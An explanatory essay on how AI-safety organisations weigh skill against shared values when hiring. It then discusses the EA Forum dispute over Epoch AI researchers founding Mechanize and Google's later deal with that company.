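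Employers' accounts suggest that qualified applicants can be rejected for reasons other than their values. One organization received 670 applications for a single job, and one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked qualified to go further. If a round has one vacancy, 19 of those 20 will be rejected even if nobody asks about their values. Another organization gave work trials to people with impressive operations careers, who did surprisingly badly, while someone with a less obviously suitable background excelled.

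Some jobs stay open for months despite all these applicants. *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* calls this an "employment marketplace failure", because people with useful skills can't find the organizations that need them. *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* places the greatest shortage in roles such as programme manager, chief of staff and founder, and recommends more programmes to train ambitious juniors for them. Someone who agreed wrote that their own outreach had focused very intensely on EA and AI safety group organizers. Such outreach may well find good people, but it won't find many with 15 years' experience.

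The interviewers warned that they were inclined to see a problem because they were trying to make the same move themselves. They found that one organization had hired a senior professional who knew nothing about AI safety to deal with outside institutions. The new employee learned enough within weeks and made the organization much more efficient. Another organization had people without an operations background running its operations and was spending time correcting their work.

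### A specialist with nowhere to go

Some employers in these interviews looked for commitment first, because they could teach a new employee about AI safety but couldn't make them care. Others looked for competence first, and thought that anyone who applied for an AI safety job at current salaries had already shown commitment. That assumption is reasonable at an organization that pays badly, but less so at one that pays well. Nobody in the field has systematically tested either approach.

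Several of them thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks to do most operations or management jobs. In the comments, someone who used to run a small AI safety organization for Australia and New Zealand was "pretty skeptical". He doubted this was possible without a lot of individual mentoring, and suspected that people who believed it had low standards. He thought a newcomer could reduce the field's competing views to a few bullet points and feel that they understood them, as he once had.

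He thought an employer could either hire a specialist and severely limit their chances of promotion, which might be awkward, or insist from the start on a reasonable level of value alignment and an ability to understand strategy. He thought the first option might work for an accountant who was happy to remain an accountant. Even then, another organization might later hire that person for a job they were unsuited to because of their experience in the field. He also admitted he had relatively little management experience.

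One of the interviewers replied that worldviews seemed hard to evaluate and asked how much knowledge he would expect for different jobs. He was busy and invited them to get in touch in a couple of weeks.

His worry about promotion is a good one, because an employer who hires a head of operations may be choosing a future director without realizing it. But the employer can hire the specialist for the job they can already do, give them time to learn about the risk, and judge their understanding of strategy when a more senior job comes up. By then it will have seen them make decisions for two or three years, which should reveal far more than an interview. It would have to tell the specialist at the start what promotion will depend on, and keep to those criteria. If promotion really depends on joining the right social circle, it would be better to tell the specialist that their advancement is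 limited than to promise them a chance at promotion.

This fits the earlier model. An outsider may score low on aims mostly because they don't yet understand them, and they can learn over time. But the low score may instead reflect disagreement, which may only become clearer with time. If the commenter is right about mentoring, teaching outsiders the aims also takes the attention of senior people, whom these organizations lack.

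### From the accountant to the director

The balance between skill and shared aims should differ by job. The judgements in this table are based on how much of each job an employer can check.

| Job | What the employer can check | What to require besides skill |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant | Almost everything, through audits and deadlines | Honesty |
| Engineer | Whether the software works | Reliability, and discretion if the work is secret |
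| Research lead | Whether the work is sound, but not always whether it matters | A good understanding of the risk |
| Grantmaker | Whether grantees did what they promised | Shared aims, and a readiness to listen to critics |
| Director | Budgets, deadlines and staff turnover | Shared aims, and experience of running something |

According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, organizations can typically hire for finance and legal work from outside the community, but often have to fill jobs such as programme management from inside because these require knowledge of the field. The 2026 interviews suggest that the best outside candidates for operations may come from other non-profits. One employer with long experience of hiring for operations had found non-profit work a better sign of a good candidate than AI safety experience or a business career, because it involves similar funding cycles and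 legal duties.

Shared values matter less for an engineer than for a research lead because someone else usually decides what the engineer builds. They matter more if the engineer starts choosing projects. Employers disagreed most about research managers. One thought that even a strong project manager would struggle without a background close to research, while another thought seniority mattered more because a manager could learn the background in weeks. Both may be right about their own teams, since a manager who keeps projects on schedule needs much less background than one who decides which projects to drop.

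In grantmaking, the main difficulty is finding people with both experience and shared aims. AI safety has only about 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide, and critics complain that those who fund policy work have rarely done any advocacy themselves. A grantmaker who spoke to Żurek, and who had started young, defended hiring young people who share the funder's aims and giving them time to learn. The grantmaker said that experienced outsiders had not always been a good choice, and that advocacy teaches people less than one might think because advocates rarely find out which of their efforts worked.

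The argument about feedback applies to inexperienced candidates too. If a veteran campaigner can't tell which efforts reduced the risk, a recent graduate can't either, and the campaigner at least knows how a bill gets through a committee. Grant budgets are also large enough to make it worth paying a lot for someone with both shared values and professional skill. If better judgement makes a tenth of a $30 million annual grant budget more useful, it improves $3 million of spending a year, many times what a funder might save by hiring someone junior.

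Funders can also hire for expertise separately from shared aims. *Deferring well*, a recruiting post for Coefficient's AI governance team, describes a grantmaker's skill as knowing which facts matter to a decision, learning them from experts, and noticing how much the experts disagree. Its author wanted people with backgrounds in machine learning, hardware or information security, including those who had never seriously considered grantmaking. Such a person could work with a colleague who knows the field's strategy well, and each could catch mistakes the other would miss.

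The case for shared aims is strongest for directors because they have the most discretion. But AI safety organizations often choose researchers as leaders, and Żurek suspects that a significant share of the field's current leaders are or were researchers. Being good at research doesn't make someone good at managing people. For the senior operations jobs that would support these directors, she has heard that employers mostly have to choose between "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors". A director who understands the risk but has never run anything should probably hire the senior and give that person real authority over budgets and staff, including the power to tell the director that a plan won't work.

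## The dispute over Epoch AI and Mechanize

Epoch AI is a non-profit that measures how fast AI is improving and forecasts its effects on the economy. Tamay Besiroglu and Jaime Sevilla co-founded it in 2022, and Sevilla became its director. One EA Forum user calculated that Open Philanthropy had given Epoch about $9 million. In February 2023 Epoch asked on the forum for money to operate until September 2025, and in December 2024 it was still advertising jobs there.

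People with very different views of AI used Epoch's research. Sevilla said that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two well-known forecasts of very rapid progress, relied heavily on it, though he disagreed with both.

### Three researchers leave

In April 2025 Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett launched Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. The company called its market "absurdly large" because the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year (quoted in Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*). Barnett had already left Epoch, and the other two planned to stay for about another month.

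Mechanize does capabilities work. It builds simulated workplaces in which an AI agent attempts a task, such as fixing a fault in an unfamiliar program. According to the job site Welcome to the Jungle, software grades each attempt, and the grade is a reward signal that helps the agent learn. The founders thought this practice could make agents more reliable and better at carrying out long plans. The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* reports that they began with software development.

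Epoch reposted the announcement on X and wished the founders luck. The person who raised the matter on the EA Forum took this as tacit endorsement. Oliver Habryka wondered whether Mechanize would have to pay to use Epoch's benchmarks. Nobody in the forum discussion showed that the founders had taken anything from Epoch, but one X user saw the new company as near-confirmation that "Epoch research was directly feeding into frontier capability work". Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor.

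### Whether they betrayed anyone

The founders could only have betrayed a safety mission if Epoch had one. Dyos called it an "industry watchdog", but on its website Epoch promised only to study what drives AI and forecast its consequences. One forum user said they had never considered Epoch part of the AI safety community. Another replied that when an organization raises money and recruits on the EA Forum without a disclaimer, people assume it broadly agrees with them. But the second user hadn't heard a good reason to blame the three founders for how Epoch presented itself.

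During the argument, Sevilla wrote that on balance he supported faster AI development and was "not very concerned about violent AI takeover". He worried more about concentration of power and people gradually losing influence. A forum user cited this post as evidence that Mechanize didn't obviously conflict with Epoch's values and that people in EA had misunderstood those values. The user then realized that Sevilla had posted it only that day. The clearest earlier statement the user found was from January 2025, when Sevilla called slowing down AI a mistake.

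Neither statement could have warned anyone who gave money in 2023. Sevilla said he had helped start Epoch to get more evidence about AI risk, had become more sceptical as he learned more, and had tried to be open about it. He also said his views were not those of his staff or the organization.

An organization that honestly changes its mind may still be spending money that donors gave for other reasons. One commenter asked whether Epoch's donors would have funded it for such a long period if they had known how its views would change. If not, Epoch might have a duty to return any remaining money or pass it on. The commenter compared Epoch to a progressive campaign group that moves towards the centre, and said such a group shouldn't spend progressives' money on its new position. But Epoch's donors had a weaker complaint than that group's donors would, because they had arguably received the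 forecasts they paid for. Someone else asked whether, by the same reasoning, 80,000 Hours would have to repay its donors for turning to AGI.

### Why the founders wanted to speed AI up

Barnett defended the company on the EA Forum. He argued that faster AI development would bring large medical, technological and economic benefits to people alive today, without predictably causing enough long-term harm to outweigh them. He also thought it unlikely that automating software engineering would set off runaway improvement in AI. One of the founders had said AGI was 30 to 40 years away.

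Besiroglu told TechCrunch that automation could raise wages, because people would be "more valuable in complementary roles that AI cannot perform". That is hard to reconcile with the company's goal, since full automation would leave no such roles. He added that people also have income from rents, dividends and government welfare. A forum user feared that people whose labour is worthless but who still own land and capital would become more profitable to rob than to trade with.

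Barnett's argument looks a lot like the present-generation case for AI safety, but it supports building AI faster, as MacAskill had warned such reasoning might. A rough calculation shows how much counting only the living could matter. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, someone who counts only the 8 billion people alive today should accept a one-year delay only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who also counts a trillion future people should accept it for a reduction of 0.006 percentage points.

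Sevilla wrote that he would not wait 100 years to cut the risk of AI being bad for the world from 15% to 1%, because everyone he knew would probably be dead by then. He would seriously consider waiting if it cut the risk by a factor of 100. That would bring the risk to 0.15%, less than one percentage point below the 1% he had turned down, so he probably hadn't worked these answers out in detail. He also said that getting AI-driven growth in 10 years instead of 20 might make a big difference to his older relatives.

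Some forum users were disappointed that Sevilla gave so much weight to his own friends and family. A defender replied that AI could hardly benefit his relatives without benefiting everyone else alive, so he was really putting existing people ahead of future ones, as many people in EA do. Another user, Jeff Kaufman, doubted that very many EAs think people should care no more about those they love than about strangers. A critic answered that someone working on AI imposes risks on others and should therefore be impartial at work, as a politician should be when voting on a law.

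### What employers should learn

Chris Leong, who posts on the EA Forum as casebash, thought organizations that forecast AI progress or test AI systems should be more careful about whom they hire. He considered it short-sighted to ask only who would do the job best, because a job also gives people skills, contacts and a reputation that they can use after they leave, including for goals their former employer doesn't share.

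Leong also worried about trust. Forecasters can learn a lot if people in the field talk to them freely, but people will be more guarded if they think a forecaster may use what they say to start a company. And a funder deciding whether to support Epoch would now have to weigh the value of its research against what its former staff might do.

Leong didn't want to hire only people who agreed with him. He wrote that he might want to empower someone diligent, honest, wise and responsible even if their views were the opposite of his in many ways. When another user suggested that a strong attraction to money or a lack of self-awareness might matter more here than philosophy, Leong agreed that "value alignment" was a simplification.

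One critic objected that a group that hires only people who expect AGI soon will produce forecasts that repeat what it already believed. This is a good objection to screening people by their timelines, but Leong hadn't proposed that. As someone else pointed out, a forecaster can expect AGI late, or put the risk of extinction at only one in 1,000, and still think it wrong to speed AI up.

Leong then posted an answer from ChatGPT, which he fully endorsed, proposing that forecasting groups welcome any view of the evidence but set strict norms about conduct, just as journalists disagree about politics but don't take bribes from the people they cover. The critic replied that contracts forbidding people to found AI companies would probably be illegal, and that an informal norm would either be too weak to stop anyone or strong enough to put off applicants who disagreed with it. That seems partly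 right, since people who consider AI safe have little reason to accept such a restriction, and a group that insists on it will end up with fewer sceptics.

Other commenters thought Epoch's funders should have done more. Barnett had been very open about his unusual views, so a worried funder could have asked about them or demanded a guarantee. One may have done so, but outsiders didn't know what Epoch or its staff had promised.

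The table gives a rough judgement of how each precaution would have worked in this case, based on what the founders have said publicly.

| Precaution | Would it have prevented Mechanize? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hire people with ties to EA | Probably not | Loses able outsiders |
| Hire people who expect AGI soon | Perhaps, by excluding at least one founder | Forecasts repeat the employer's assumptions |
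| Hire people who think AI could kill everyone | Probably | Fewer sceptics to catch mistakes |
| Ask applicants whether they would work on capabilities | Only if they already knew and said so | Very little |
| Limit later use of benchmarks and private data | No, though it might have slowed the company | Legal work |
| Forbid staff to found AI companies | Only if a court would enforce it | Puts off good applicants |

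None of these precautions changes the incentives. As one commenter noted, a forecaster who thinks AI is safe can make a fortune from it, provided they don't change their mind. One who thinks it is dangerous has no comparable opportunity. Even honest people may find it harder to take new evidence of danger seriously if doing so would mean giving up their company.

### Would EA values have stopped them?

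The founders had ties to effective altruism. One of the company's defenders on the forum praised Barnett's writing on the rights of AI systems and said that Besiroglu had taken the Giving What We Can pledge. Barnett had also written scripts for Rational Animations, a video channel that covers AI risk. Marcus Abramovitch, an early investor in Mechanize, wrote on the forum that he had given about $450,000 to animal welfare in five months, and that he would have given less without this investment.

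An interviewer who checked for ties to EA would therefore have found some, and a pledge to give away part of one's income is better evidence of altruism than attending a conference. The case is a poor argument for hiring people because they belong to the movement, or for believing that recruits from outside it are more likely to move into capabilities work.

Disagreement about the facts explains more. A forum user who had listened to three podcasts with people from Epoch, including the founders, was very confident that they didn't accept the standard arguments for AI risk at all. If they are right that the risk is low, speeding up medical progress is altruistic. Several critics suspected that money had influenced the founders' judgement, though Leong, who raised the possibility, said he had no way of knowing. Another commenter thought the founders' scepticism went back too far for money to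 explain it.

Values may still have contributed through the weight the founders give to future people. One way to find out would be to ask each founder how likely a catastrophe would have to be before they stopped. If Barnett said 2%, his disagreement with his critics would be mostly about facts, but if he would carry on at 20% for the sake of people alive now, it would be largely about how much future people matter. Sevilla's answer about waiting 100 years is the closest the forum discussion comes to addressing this question, but he didn't join Mechanize.

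A written agreement could have dealt with part of the dispute, whatever the founders believed. Epoch could have told staff which data and benchmarks they were free to use elsewhere, and told donors that it took no position on whether AI development should speed up or slow down. Some people would still have thought Mechanize harmful, but they would have had less reason to call its founding a betrayal.

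Three colleagues with similar opinions left the same organization to found one company. Leong found it striking that all three came from there, but their departures are closer to one decision than to three. Nobody has counted the forecasters with similar views who stayed in their jobs or left to do something harmless, and they would be unlikely to draw the 52 comments that this case drew on the EA Forum. Still, one harmful founder can outweigh many ordinary recruits in the break-even formula.

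### From forecasting to Google

In 2025, one forum user thought it strange that people treated Mechanize as a serious threat, since most AI start-ups with grand ambitions fail to achieve them. The company has done much better than the user expected. Mechanize's *Junior Software Engineer* (2026), a job advert from February, says that the company sells its training environments to "the leading AI labs" and still aims to automate the entire economy. Applicants had to be able to program but didn't need AI experience.

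凤凰网's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), a Chinese report, describes a test Mechanize released in May that gives an AI agent 24 hours to write a working Game Boy Advance emulator from scratch. Tests like this help people judge how capable AI systems are, which was also Epoch's business. Mechanize's customers can use similar tasks to make their systems more capable.

By August, Google was discussing a deal to hire some of Mechanize's staff and license its technology. Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, puts the deal's value at more than $1.5 billion, or over $40 million per employee. Investors had valued the whole company at $500 million in April. 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), another Chinese report, says that Google had completed the deal by 12 September and that Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed he had worked at Google DeepMind since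 August. The $1.5 billion figure came from anonymous sources during negotiations, so the final price may be different.

Google was apparently willing to pay a lot for help with AI coding, so Mechanize is probably big enough to matter. It is much less clear how much Mechanize has sped up AI, because Google and the other big companies could have built training environments themselves or bought them elsewhere.

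Epoch still measures AI progress. Leong had expected the affair to make it harder for Epoch to raise money, but the defender who mentioned Besiroglu's pledge later wrote that Epoch seemed to be doing well. Leong also called for a rival forecasting group whose staff could be trusted with sensitive findings about where AI is heading. Someone at Epoch replied that METR and several others already did overlapping work, and that more competitors would be welcome.

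Under the terms that 凤凰网 reported in August, Mechanize would remain a separate company and keep its technology. Google's licence would not be exclusive, so Mechanize could go on selling to Google's competitors.
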